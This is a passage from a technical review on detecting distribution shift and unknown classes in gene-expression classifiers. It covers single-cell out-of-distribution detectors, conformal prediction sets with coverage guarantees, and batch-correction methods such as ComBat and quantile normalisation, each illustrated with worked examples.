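Theunissen and colleagues found that a new patient made little difference to accuracy on average, especially in the immune data. Saran and colleagues likewise found that new samples had little effect on their bone-marrow classifiers. But accuracy clearly fell for a few patients in the Theunissen study. Ensembles and energy scores flagged most of these patients, though not consistently across data sets.

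### Detection after integration

Integration software adjusts single-cell data so that cells of the same type from different sources lie close together. This should help the classifier, but it could hide a novel type by moving its cells onto those of a known type. In *Domain Adaptive and Fine-grained Anomaly Detection for Single-cell Sequencing Data and Beyond*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2024) similarly warn that correcting for technical differences can merge distinct types of abnormal cell.

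Theunissen and colleagues concluded that the chronic lung disease data had probably been integrated already, because they saw no clear separation between diseased and control cells in their plots. Accuracy on the new cells fell much less than in the other two collections, but the detectors were also worse at finding novel cell types.

To test whether integration had caused the weaker results in the disease data, the researchers integrated the immune and lung data and repeated the analysis. This did not seem to make novel cell types harder to detect. They therefore attribute the weaker results to the biology of the diseases or to the larger number of patients, whose cells vary more. The integration was imperfect, so a more complete correction might still hide novel cell types.

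They recommend integrating the new data with the reference and then using energy, which did best overall, requires no retraining and adds almost no computation.

Posterior networks performed worst. They classified known cells less accurately than the other methods, and their results varied so much that the researchers averaged three runs. They learned nothing from the chronic lung disease data. The training loss did not change even when the researchers tried learning rates from 0.1 to 0.00000001 and trained for longer. Theunissen and colleagues suspect that the density estimates caused this failure. The lung dataset had more than 45,000 genes and 78 training cell types, while the others had at most about 15,000 genes and 13 types, but the researchers did not establish which difference mattered.

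### Removed cell types and real shifts

Most tests of novel cell types are artificial, like those that removed astrocytes or alpha cells from the reference. *SpikGPT* (2025) reports success on alpha cells by labeling a cell unknown if its highest probability is below 0.95. In *CellPredX, a computational framework*, two of the three tests of novel types removed cells from the reference, while the third used dendritic cells, which were naturally missing from it.

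Theunissen and colleagues ran a removal test on control cells from the chronic lung disease data. They removed the rarest types, which together made up at most about 2%, 5% or 10% of the cells. A few types were very common, so this removed 22, 34 or 42 of the 60 types. Nearest neighbours did best, with AUROCs of 0.828, 0.865 and 0.801, respectively.

In the disease tests from the same collection, the best detectors were ensembles and energy, with lower AUROCs (0.756 and 0.705). A developer relying on the removal test would have chosen a different detector and expected better results.

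One likely reason is that the removed cells came from the same patients and laboratories as the training cells, so the detector only had to flag the missing types. In a real shift the known types change too, and the detector should accept the changed cells while still flagging novel types. The nearest-neighbour score rises whenever a cell moves away from the training cells in the network's features, whether its type is known or novel, which may be why it no longer ranked first.

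Removal tests can still show whether a detector can recognise a particular missing cell type. They would be more realistic if the test cells also came from another laboratory, as in the alpha-cell comparison by Qi and colleagues. *BASILISC* uses the same idea across batches.

### Detectors built for single cells

Wu, Zuo and Xie (2024), in *eDOC*, combine evidential learning with a transformer, a type of network that reads a cell's genes one after another. For each of K known types the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, and the uncertainty is

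u = K / Σ (e_k + 1).

With no evidence for any cell type, u is 1. The researchers flag cells with u above 0.1, so with eight known types, a cell needs total evidence of at least 72 to avoid being flagged.

The network also computes u after each gene. If u rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the network processes the next gene, that gene helped make the cell look unfamiliar. The effect depends on which genes came before, so Wu and colleagues repeat the calculation with the genes in different orders. Knowing which genes made a flagged cell look unfamiliar could help a biologist work out what the cell is.

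The main test used one collection of blood cells with 11 types, eight for training and three treated as OOD. The score was F1, which combines the share of accepted cells that belonged to the eight training types with the share of cells of those types that the detector accepted.

| Known cells in test data | eDOC | Highest class probability | Accepting every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
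| 50% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 88.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The last column is the F1 of a detector that accepts every cell, which works out to 2p/(1 + p) when a fraction p of the cells is known. The F1 values for the highest class probability match this column exactly, so at the chosen threshold this baseline was no better than having no detector. A stricter threshold might have improved it, and AUROC would have shown whether its scores contained any useful information.

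eDOC did improve on accepting everything, but its scores leave room for many errors. With 25% known cells, an F1 of 60.1% could mean that it accepted every known cell and 44% of the unseen ones. The test also involved no change of laboratory, protocol or tissue.

Xu and colleagues designed ACSleuth to handle changes such as a new laboratory. It trains a network to reconstruct normal cells from a reference data set, then applies the network to a new data set that contains both normal and abnormal cells. A new laboratory increases the reconstruction error even for normal cells, so ACSleuth looks for the two groups of cells within the new data whose errors differ most.

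Suppose normal cells have an error of 1 in the reference, and a new laboratory adds 3 to every error. Normal cells now have an error of 4 and tumour cells 7, so a threshold of 3, set on the reference, would flag every cell. The two groups still differ by 3, so comparing the new cells with each other can still separate them. This depends on the laboratory effect being similar for all cells.

Across 17 experiments, ACSleuth's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. In three tests where the pancreas reference and the new cells came from different sequencing technologies, it reached 0.85, 0.93 and 0.88, compared with 0.78, 0.84 and 0.81 for the best competing method in each. It was weaker on some skin cancers, where CAMLU did better. In one skin cancer test, a general anomaly detector called ICL had an AUROC of 0.14, so it usually ranked tumour cells as less anomalous than normal cells.

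The three studies measured different things, so their scores are not comparable:

| Study | Training data | OOD cells | Change of source | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theunissen and colleagues | Labelled cells | Novel types, or all new cells | Patient, protocol, tissue or disease | AUROC, including cells from the original source |
| Wu and colleagues | Eight labelled types | Three removed types | None in the main test | F1 at one threshold |
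| Xu and colleagues | Normal cells only | Types absent from the normal reference | Experimental conditions, sequencing technology or kind of data | AUROC among the new cells |

Xu and colleagues' AUROC is stricter in one respect, because a detector cannot raise it by recognising that cells come from a new laboratory. But ACSleuth cannot score any cell until it has a whole data set, and every cell type missing from its reference counts as abnormal, even if it is healthy.

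### From single cells to bulk clinical profiles

A bulk classifier that uses energy scores may also miss changes in genes it doesn't use. Artificial tests have limits here too. For example, removing one sarcoma class at a time from the methylation data of Alom and colleagues would not show how their detectors handle a new class from a new hospital.

The AUROCs themselves probably do not carry over from single-cell to bulk data, partly because a bulk profile dilutes a novel cell type. Suppose a gene has a reading of 100 in an unseen cell type and 2 in all other cells. In single-cell data, the unseen cell stands out at 100. If the type supplies 5% of the RNA in a biopsy, the bulk reading is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9, which ordinary variation between patients might also produce. A new tumour type that makes up most of the biopsy would be diluted much less.

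A single-cell experiment also yields thousands of profiles per patient, enough to compare their distribution with the reference or integrate them with it. A clinic usually has only one bulk profile per patient, so it would need profiles from many patients at a new source before it could use integration, scXMatch or ACSleuth this way. The first patients would need their results before enough profiles had been collected.

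The number of cells also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Cells from one person share that person's biology and the way the laboratory handled the sample, so the 9,581 bone-marrow cells are not independent tests of how a detector would perform at a new hospital. A study of 200 bulk tumours from 200 patients could be better evidence about future patients, even though its AUROC would have a wider margin of error over samples.

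Theunissen and colleagues left out concept shift because they consider it absent from cell-type annotation, in which a given profile should belong to the same cell type wherever the cell came from. This assumption may hold fairly well for tumour-type classifiers, but it is a poor one for predicting prognosis and drug response.

The bulk models in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* detected a change of platform more easily than purely biological differences, whereas the single-cell detectors identified new cell types more reliably than new protocols. The studies used different models, scores and definitions of OOD, so neither pattern is a reliable guide to how a detector will perform on a new clinical test.

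## Prediction sets and abstention with coverage guarantees

The detectors described so far give each sample a score, but their thresholds come with no guarantee for new patients. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing the single predicted class with a set of classes, sized to contain the correct class for, say, 90% of patients. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a bad one, as long as the new patients resemble those used to set the threshold.

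### Building a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained classifier as it is. It needs a calibration set of n labelled samples that the classifier did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure:

1. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, α. For 90% coverage, α = 0.1.
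2. Give each calibration sample the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.
3. Sort the scores and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new profile, put every class with a probability of at least 1 − q in the set.

Suppose a tumour classifier has 19 calibration samples with these scores:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.70, 0.91.

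For a 90% target, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score, 0.70. The set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. A tumour with probabilities of 0.85 for lung, 0.10 for colon and 0.05 for breast gets the set {lung}, while one with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets {lung, colon}. With four or more classes, the set can also be empty, because every class may have a probability below 0.30.

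The 90% comes from ranking the new sample's score among the 19 calibration scores. If the new sample is no different from the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The set misses the correct class only when the new score is above the 18th smallest calibration score, which means rank 19 or 20. Coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%. In general, if no two scores are equal, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

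By this argument, a poor classifier gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are so large that they tell the doctor little. Very small calibration sets also produce large prediction sets. With eight calibration samples, the position for a 90% target is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the prediction set must include every class. A 90% target needs at least 9 calibration samples, and a 95% target needs at least 19.

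### Coverage is an average

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have drawn, but a laboratory draws only one and keeps its threshold for years. With 19 calibration samples, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(18, 2) distribution. The mean is 90%, but about one set in five gives less than 85%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found the same problem with microscope images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration samples, 19% of calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, and the shortfall disappeared only at 200 samples. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 samples, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92% but is more than most gene-expression studies can set aside.

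The guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage is 90% even if the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of patients and never for the other 10%. Lysenkova Wiklander, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Error Reduction in Leukemia Machine Learning Classification With Conformal Prediction*, found a less extreme imbalance when predicting subtypes of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia from RNA sequencing. They used a method closely related to split conformal prediction and allowed a miss rate of 15%. The average miss rate was 14.8%, but it ranged from 0% for some subtypes to 55% for the *BCR::ABL1*-like subtype.

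Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, deals with this by computing a separate q for each class. Coverage reaches the target within every class, so unlike in the ordinary version, it also holds under a pure label shift. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* describes a test in which resampling the images to change the class frequencies broke the ordinary version's guarantee.

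*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) proposes resampling or weighting the calibration set to match the class frequencies in the clinic, which requires knowing those frequencies. Class-conditional thresholds work without them but need enough calibration samples in every class, which rare tumour types seldom have.

### Exchangeability and how the guarantee fails

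Samples are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes all 20 ranks equally likely in the example. A sample from another laboratory may not be exchangeable with the others.

Suppose a new laboratory's platform lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.25 for every tumour, or to zero where it was already below 0.25. Each score rises by up to 0.25, but q stays at 0.70. If the 19 calibration tumours went through the new platform, only the 15 with original scores of 0.45 or less would still have the correct class in their sets. Coverage of the 19 tumours would fall from 18 to 15, or 79%.

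Unseen tumour types are a worse problem, because a prediction set can contain only known classes. If 5% of a clinic's patients have an unseen type and coverage is 90% for the rest, overall coverage is 85.5%, but coverage is zero for the patients with unseen types, who most need a warning. Their prediction sets may not be any larger than other patients' sets. For example, if a classifier assigns a 99% probability of lung cancer to a sarcoma, the set is {lung}.

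The size of the coverage loss under distribution shift is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, compares several prediction tasks on tabular data. Coverage ranged from 84% to 99.9% on validation data, but from 12% to 100% after the shift.

### Weighting for covariate shift

If only the distribution of the profiles has changed, weighting can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration sample the weight

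w(x) = P′(x) / P(x),

which is how much more common its profile is in the new population than in the old one. The new sample gets a weight by the same formula. The threshold q becomes the smallest score at which the calibration samples up to that score hold a share 1 − α of the total weight, including the new sample's.

In the running example, suppose the calibration tumours with scores of 0.40, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.91 had little tumour tissue, and such samples are three times as common in the new clinic. Each of these four gets a weight of 3 and, for simplicity, each of the other 15 gets a weight of 1. A new sample with little tumour tissue also has a weight of 3, so the total is 15 + 12 + 3 = 30. Samples with scores up to 0.70 have 24/30 (80%) of the weight, and those up to 0.91 have 27/30 (90%). The threshold therefore rises from 0.70 to 0.91, and the set now includes every class with a probability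 of at least 0.09.

A new sample with a weight of 10 would bring the total to 37. The calibration samples would then hold only 27/37 of the weight, or 73%, so the prediction set would have to include every class. The method therefore gives no definite answer for profiles that were very rare in the calibration data. Unequal weights also reduce the effective size of the calibration set. By a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 19 samples here are equivalent to about 14 equally weighted samples.

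Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% without a shift and fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to create a shift. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8%.

They knew the true weights because they had created the shift. A hospital has to estimate them from unlabelled profiles, usually by training a second classifier to tell new profiles from old ones. With thousands of genes and a strong batch effect, that classifier may separate the two groups perfectly. If it does, no calibration sample resembles the new ones, so weighting cannot help. The method also assumes that the relation between label and profile is unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, extends it to cases where that relation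 changes too, using samples from both populations.

In August 2026, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues tried estimated weights on gene-expression data in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*. They trained a classifier of two pancreatic cancer subtypes, classical and basal-like, on one cohort of 140 tumours and applied it to another of 150. It ranked the new tumours well, with an AUROC of 0.938. But the prediction sets contained the true subtype for only 84.7% of them, against a target of 95%, and weighting did not change this coverage.

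There may have been little covariate shift to correct, since a classifier trained to tell the two cohorts apart using the genes that define the subtypes reached an AUROC of only 0.58. The more likely problem is a concept shift in the labels, which these weights cannot correct. The researchers labelled each tumour by comparing its subtype genes with the average of its own cohort, so the same tumour could be classical in one cohort and basal-like in the other, much as can happen with PAM50.

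### Sepsis deaths in four cohorts

*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, July 2026) tested conformal prediction on the harder problem of predicting from blood samples which patients with sepsis would die. The data came from four public cohorts with 936 patients in total, of whom 248 died.

| Cohort | Patients | Deaths |
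|---|---|---|
| GAinS | 371 | 108 |
| GSE65682 | 479 | 114 |
| GSE95233 | 51 | 17 |
| GSE54514 | 35 | 9 |

They left out each of the four cohorts in turn, fitted a logistic regression to 70% of the patients in the other three, and calibrated it on the remaining 30%. They compared three kinds of input: the activity of 7,660 genes, 50 pathway scores that each summarise a group of related genes, and both together. The results below are averages over the left-out cohorts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival.

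| Input | Coverage (target 90%) | Average gap from target | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 56.4% | 36.6 points | 0.589 | 0.578 | 0.548 |
| Pathways | 91.0% | 2.6 points | 0.211 | 0.256 | 0.563 |
| Both | 56.4% | 36.7 points | 0.595 | 0.585 | 0.549 |

The gene model's prediction sets included the correct outcome for 56.4% of patients, 33.6 points below the 90% target. Its average gap across cohorts was larger than that, so coverage must have been above the target in at least one cohort and even further below it in others. The pathway model met its coverage target, but its predictions were poor. Its Brier score of 0.256 was worse than the 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% risk of death, or the score of about 0.19 from giving everyone the overall death rate of 26%.

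A model this weak can reach 91% coverage only by abstaining often, which here means returning both "survives" and "dies". The paper plots its abstention rates without listing them, but the coverage limits them. Suppose the pathway model's one-class answers were right 74% of the time, the accuracy of always predicting survival. It would then have to abstain for about two thirds of patients to reach 91%. The gene model abstained for at most 56% of patients, since every two-class set counts as covered.

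Tuning may account for part of the difference between genes and pathways. When Shukla and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on large weights by testing across the training cohorts, the gene model's AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.608, and the pathway model's fell from 0.563 to 0.514. The coverage figures appear to come from the untuned models.

The researchers also calibrated with labels from the left-out cohort, which brought coverage close to 90% for all three inputs. They conclude that the shift between hospitals caused most of the failure. However, local calibration changes only the threshold and not the ranking of patients, so a model with an AUROC of 0.55 produces sets that meet the coverage target but mostly contain both outcomes.

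Two very small cohorts, GSE95233 and GSE54514, contain 9% of the patients but determine half of each average. With 35 patients and a true coverage of 90%, chance alone could easily produce a measured coverage anywhere from 80% to 100%. The gene model's failure is too large for chance to explain, but the pathway model's closeness to the target is less certain than it appears in the table.

### Lymphoma subtypes in 789 new samples

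In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) started with a better classifier. It assigns diffuse large B-cell lymphomas to one of three subtypes (ABC, GCB and MHG) using 20 microarray measurements. They calibrated it for 95% coverage and applied it to 789 samples from another study.

The plain model got 129 samples wrong (16.3%). The conformal version flagged 112 of these as uncertain by returning more than one subtype, and it gave a single subtype for 482 samples overall. If each single-subtype result matches the plain model's prediction, 17 of those 482 were wrong.

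| Plain model | One subtype | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 465 | 195 | 660 |
| Wrong | 17 | 112 | 129 |
| Total | 482 | 307 | 789 |

The paper reports 26 errors for the conformal model, of which only 17 went unflagged. The other nine are probably two-subtype sets that leave out the correct subtype, so a doctor who trusted one of these sets would be choosing between two wrong answers.

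A table in the paper reports that the model flagged 38.18% of samples, or about 301, but the sets listed in the text add up to 318. Depending on which count is right, the model flagged between 189 and 206 of the 660 correct predictions, or about 30%.

Papangelou and colleagues describe the drop from 129 errors to 26 as an 80% reduction in risk. Most of the errors that disappeared became referrals, and about 195 patients with correct predictions were also referred. The flags still caught 112 of the 129 errors, whereas flagging 307 samples at random would have caught about 50. The error rate among the one-subtype answers fell to 17 of 482, or 3.5%.

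Coverage was about 97%, above the target, even though a maximum mean discrepancy test, which compares two collections of profiles, had detected a difference between the studies (p = 0.017). The shift seems to have been mild, since both studies used preserved biopsies and the same type of array, and the plain model's error rate on the new samples was almost the same as on held-out samples from its own study (16.25%). The result shows that a detectable shift can be harmless, but it is weak evidence about how coverage holds up when the platform changes.

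A more demanding test used 278 patients from the original study whose lymphomas the reference method had left unclassified. The conformal model still assigned a single subtype to 84 of them (30%), compared with about 64% of ordinary test patients.

### Cases answered and errors among them

Any rule for abstaining has to balance two quantities:

- the share answered, which is the number of patients who get a single class divided by all patients;
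- the error among answers, which is the number of wrong single classes divided by the number of patients who get one.

In the lymphoma study, the plain model answered 100% of cases with an error of 16.3%, and the conformal version answered 61% with an error of 3.5%.

A model that meets its conformal coverage guarantee can still have a high error rate among its definite answers. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one of two possible outcomes, and a model with 90% coverage returns both outcomes for 700 of them. Those 700 all count as covered, so the 100 permitted misses can all fall among the other 300, who each get a single predicted outcome, and one in three of those predictions would be wrong.

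With two classes and q above 0.5, the set contains both classes exactly when the higher probability is at most q. Abstaining on two-class sets is therefore the same as rejecting every prediction below a confidence threshold. Conformal prediction chooses that threshold in a principled way, but it ranks patients no better than the model's confidence already does, and it still accepts confident errors.

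The pancreatic study shows the trade-offs that a coverage guarantee can involve. Yasar and colleagues first enlarged the calibration set from 21 to 70 tumours, all from their own training cohort, but coverage in the new cohort still fell short of every target. They then calibrated on 37 labelled tumours from the new cohort, leaving the classifier unchanged, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The last column gives an upper bound on the error among answers, calculated from the other figures.

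| Target coverage | Actual coverage | Share answered | Error among answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.4% | 39% | 4% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 51% | 5% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 94% | 11% |

Local calibration restored coverage, but at the 95% target the model abstained on 61% of tumours, leaving them for expert review. Yasar and colleagues recommend targets of 80–90%, with experts reviewing the tumours on which the model abstains. In the uncalibrated transfer, the model abstained most often on tumours near the boundary between the subtypes and never on those far from it, so experts would at least be reviewing mostly cases that are hard for biological reasons.

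With more than two classes, a larger set may still help a doctor. In the leukaemia study, the original classifier missed the subtype of 23 of 257 patients (8.95%) from cohorts not used for calibration. Lysenkova Wiklander and colleagues reduced this to 3.5% with a tolerance of 7.5%, while the average set grew to 1.53 subtypes. For *BCR::ABL1*-like leukaemia, the miss rate fell from 91% to 36%. Under the shift to these new cohorts, the classifier made fewer errors than in the calibration data, so misses stayed below the tolerance and the sets were larger than necessary.

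### Conformal p-values for single cells

An empty prediction set can indicate an unknown class, but empty sets are rarer at lower tolerances, because a stricter coverage target lets less likely classes into the set. The leukaemia study included 126 patients whose subtype nobody had established. At a tolerance of 15%, 27% of them got an empty set, compared with about 6% of patients with a known subtype. At 7.5%, only 17% of the unclassified patients did. The researchers count this as an improvement because more patients get a suggestion, but an empty set is the right result for a patient whose subtype the classifier has never seen.

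López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, avoid this conflict by checking for unknown cell types before they build any prediction sets. Their detector is an autoencoder, and a cell's score s is its reconstruction error. They convert it to a conformal p-value,

p = (1 + number of calibration cells with a score of at least s) / (n + 1).

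With 99 calibration cells, four of which score at least as high as the new cell, p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. (The paper divides by n, the number of calibration cells, instead of n + 1, which would allow p to exceed 1.) Flagging every cell with p ≤ 0.05 wrongly flags at most 5% of known cells on average, provided the new cells are exchangeable with the calibration cells.

When unknown cells are rare, most flags can be false. In one test, the researchers removed naive B cells from the reference, and these made up about 1.5% of the new cells. With a threshold of 0.05, wrongly flagged known cells could make up nearly 5% of the new cells. In that case, even if every naive B cell were caught, about three quarters of the flags would be false.

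The p-values can also show when the exchangeability assumption has failed. If the new cells are exchangeable with the calibration cells, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are uniform. Among 1,000 new cells, about 100 should then have p ≤ 0.1. If 350 do, the assumption has probably failed.

The lung experiments used immune cells from healthy donors as the reference. When the new cells also came from healthy lungs, false alarms stayed within the limit. The p-values were close to uniform apart from a modest peak near zero, which the researchers attribute to leftover batch effects or small biological differences. Adding cell types missing from the reference produced more very low p-values. With cells from lung cancer patients, the p-values were far from uniform and false alarms exceeded the limit, even though the cells belonged to known types.

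The p-values alone therefore cannot show whether a peak near zero comes from unknown cell types or from known types that have changed. In one of four pancreas experiments, the detector caught most of the unknown cells at a threshold of 0.1, but the coverage of the prediction sets was still well below target. Coverage recovered only when López-De-Castro and colleagues raised the threshold further, which suggests that some known cells also violated the assumption. Discarding those cells restored coverage but left them unlabeled.

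The check needs many samples, so a clinic with one bulk profile per patient could not use it at first. It also cannot detect a pure concept shift, because these p-values depend only on the profiles. After a shift like the one suspected in the pancreatic study, the prediction sets could miss their coverage target while the p-values stayed uniform.

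## Making predictions hold across platforms and cohorts

Detectors and prediction sets can flag an unfamiliar profile, but they don't change the prediction. To keep predictions accurate after a shift, developers can correct the new data, choose features that barely change between laboratories, train the model differently, or start from a model pretrained on many other data sets.

### Quantile normalisation

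Quantile normalisation gives every sample the same set of values, so that samples differ only in which gene has which value. Software replaces the lowest reading in a new sample with the average lowest reading of the training samples, the second lowest with the average second lowest, and so on. If these averages are 1, 3 and 8 for three genes, a new sample with readings of 20, 5 and 11 becomes 8, 1 and 3. The result would be the same if a more sensitive machine had recorded 200, 50 and 110.

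This normalisation removes distortions that affect all of a sample's genes alike, but not those that affect only some genes, because these change the genes' order. It also assumes that all samples have the same overall distribution of gene activity. If a tumour really does have far more highly active genes than usual, normalisation lowers some of them to ordinary values.

Deng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization and Selecting Non-Differentially Expressed Genes Improve Machine Learning Modelling*, classified the subtypes of about 520 breast cancers that TCGA had measured with both microarrays and RNA sequencing. They normalised each sample using genes whose activity hardly differed between subtypes, and classified it using genes that did differ. They trained models on profiles from one platform and tested them on different patients' profiles from the other platform. The combination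 of log transformation, quantile normalisation and a neural network seemed to work best. All the patients came from TCGA, so the study did not test whether the method works on a different cohort.

### ComBat

ComBat corrects each gene separately. Moir, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *The significance of molecular heterogeneity in breast cancer batch correction*, describe it as a location-and-scale method, because it models both the mean and the spread of each batch. For gene g in sample j of batch i, the model is

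y = α_g + β_g·c_j + γ_gi + δ_gi·ε,

where α_g is the gene's overall average and c_j holds known characteristics of the sample, such as tumour subtype, if the user supplies them. The batch shifts the reading by γ_gi and stretches the remaining variation ε by δ_gi. The corrected reading is

y* = α_g + β_g·c_j + (y − α_g − β_g·c_j − γ_gi) / δ_gi.

For example, if the overall average is 6, the shift is 2, the stretch is 1.5 and there are no known characteristics to account for, a reading of 11 becomes 6 + (11 − 6 − 2)/1.5 = 8.

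Estimates of gene shifts from a small batch are noisy, so ComBat pulls each gene's estimate towards the average shift of all genes in the batch. Suppose a gene's estimated shift is 2.0 and the average is 0.5. The true shifts vary between genes with variance 0.25, and the noise in each sample has variance 1. With four samples, ComBat weights the estimate and the average equally and uses 1.25. With 100 samples, it uses 1.94.

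Estimating a batch's shift from its average requires several new samples. If a batch contains only one, the average is that sample, and subtracting the apparent shift sets every gene to its training average, so a lung tumour and a colon tumour would end up with the same profile. The standard error of the estimated shift is half a standard deviation with four samples and a fifth of one with 25. Reference-batch ComBat leaves the training data unchanged and adjusts only the new batch, so developers don't have to retrain the classifier, but it still needs several new samples to estimate the shift.

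### When the cohorts contain different tumours

Adjusting two batches to have the same average is right only if they contain the same mix of patients. Otherwise, tumours that had the same reading before the adjustment can have different readings after it, as with PAM50 centring.

Moir and colleagues found this kind of damage in METABRIC, a collection of 1,992 breast cancers in two batches. Within each PAM50 subtype, they compared the batches on *ESR1* (the gene for the oestrogen receptor), *ERBB2* (the gene for HER2) and *AURKA*, which is involved in cell division. Before correction, *ESR1* did not differ significantly between the two batches in basal-like tumours. Standard ComBat created a difference (p < 0.001) and failed to remove the existing differences in both luminal subtypes. It also created a difference in *ERBB2* among HER2-enriched tumours, the subtype for which that gene matters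 most. In a second collection with three batches, correction again introduced a difference in *ESR1* among basal-like tumours.

Giving ComBat the subtype as a known characteristic removed many of the differences, but ComBat still introduced the difference in *ESR1* among METABRIC's basal-like tumours. Correcting each subtype separately worked best overall, although differences in *ESR1* remained in HER2-enriched and luminal B tumours.

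The comparison somewhat favours separate correction, which aligns the batches within each subtype, because the researchers judged success by that alignment. The method would have scored just as well if it had erased a real difference, such as one due to age. Both remedies also require knowing every new tumour's subtype in advance, and the subtype may be what the model is supposed to predict.

### Sixteen ways to prepare the same data

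Van, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of RNA-Seq data preprocessing pipelines for transcriptomic predictions*, measured how such corrections affect a classifier that predicts tissue of origin. They trained a support vector machine on 6,295 TCGA samples from 14 kinds of tissue. One outside test set held 3,340 healthy samples from GTEx, and the other held 876 samples, mostly cancers, from the public sources ICGC and GEO.

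They combined four choices of normalisation with or without batch correction and with or without scaling each gene to a range of 0 to 1, giving 16 combinations. For batch correction they used limma, which subtracts the estimated effect of each batch without ComBat's shrinkage. The table gives the weighted F1 for seven of the combinations. Weighted F1 is a weighted average of the tissues' F1 scores. A tissue's F1 falls when the model misses samples of that tissue or wrongly assigns other samples to it.

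| Preparation | GTEx | ICGC/GEO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Quantile normalisation to the training values | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Quantile normalisation gene by gene | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Scaling | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Batch correction | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Quantile normalisation, batch correction and scaling | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gene-by-gene normalisation and batch correction | 0.73 | 0.22 |

All eight combinations with batch correction improved the result on GTEx. On ICGC/GEO, none of the 15 alternatives beat leaving the data alone, and those with batch correction reached only 0.22 to 0.59. TULIP, a neural network that other researchers had trained on TCGA, showed a similar pattern.

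Van and colleagues suspect that the unbalanced mix of tissues in ICGC/GEO caused part of the harm. Liver samples made up 40% of that test set but only 5% of the training data. Gene-by-gene normalisation forces each gene to have the same distribution in the test set as in the training data. If only liver samples have a very high albumin reading, after normalisation only about 46 of the 876 test samples can have such a reading, although 349 come from the liver.

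Training on just the six tissues in ICGC/GEO did not help, but liver would still have made up only 12% of the training samples. The test samples also came from studies with different protocols, so a single correction could not fit them all.

Even on GTEx, where the average improved, the F1 for pancreas fell from 0.78 to 0.01 with the best combination. Stomach and oesophagus improved. One sequencing centre had processed all of TCGA's stomach and oesophageal cancers in this study, and another had processed everything else, so batch and class were confounded. Without correction, the model recognised only 1% of the 706 healthy stomach and oesophagus samples. With the best combination it recognised 71%, and the F1 for this class rose from 0.04 to 0.59.

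The corrected model misclassified about 550 samples from organs other than the stomach and oesophagus, and it labelled about 500 of them as stomach or oesophagus. Most of the 263 pancreas samples must therefore have been among those 500.

Correcting training and test data together can also make results look too good, because information from the test samples leaks into training. Reference-batch ComBat avoids this. Van and colleagues still saw slightly smaller improvements on GTEx with it, and they conclude that any overestimate was minor.

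### Ranks and gene pairs

Some features need no correction and no other new samples. The simplest is which of two genes is more active within one sample. Suppose gene A is usually more active than gene B in lung tumours, and less active in colon tumours. One model classifies a tumour as lung if A exceeds B by at least 25, and another does so if A exceeds B at all. If a new platform records 0.4 times the old reading plus 5, the gap between A and B shrinks to 0.4 times its old size, so the first model can miss lung tumours it would have identified on the old platform. The second model's predictions stay the same because the order of A and B doesn't change.

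| | Gene A | Gene B | Difference | Rule "A − B ≥ 25" | Rule "A > B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old platform | 80 | 30 | 50 | Lung | Lung |
| New platform | 37 | 17 | 20 | Colon | Lung |

The pair rule gives the same call after any change that keeps the order of the two readings, such as taking logarithms. It can fail if the new platform measures the two genes differently. If the platform tripled the reading for gene B alone, B would read 51 and the call would change to colon.

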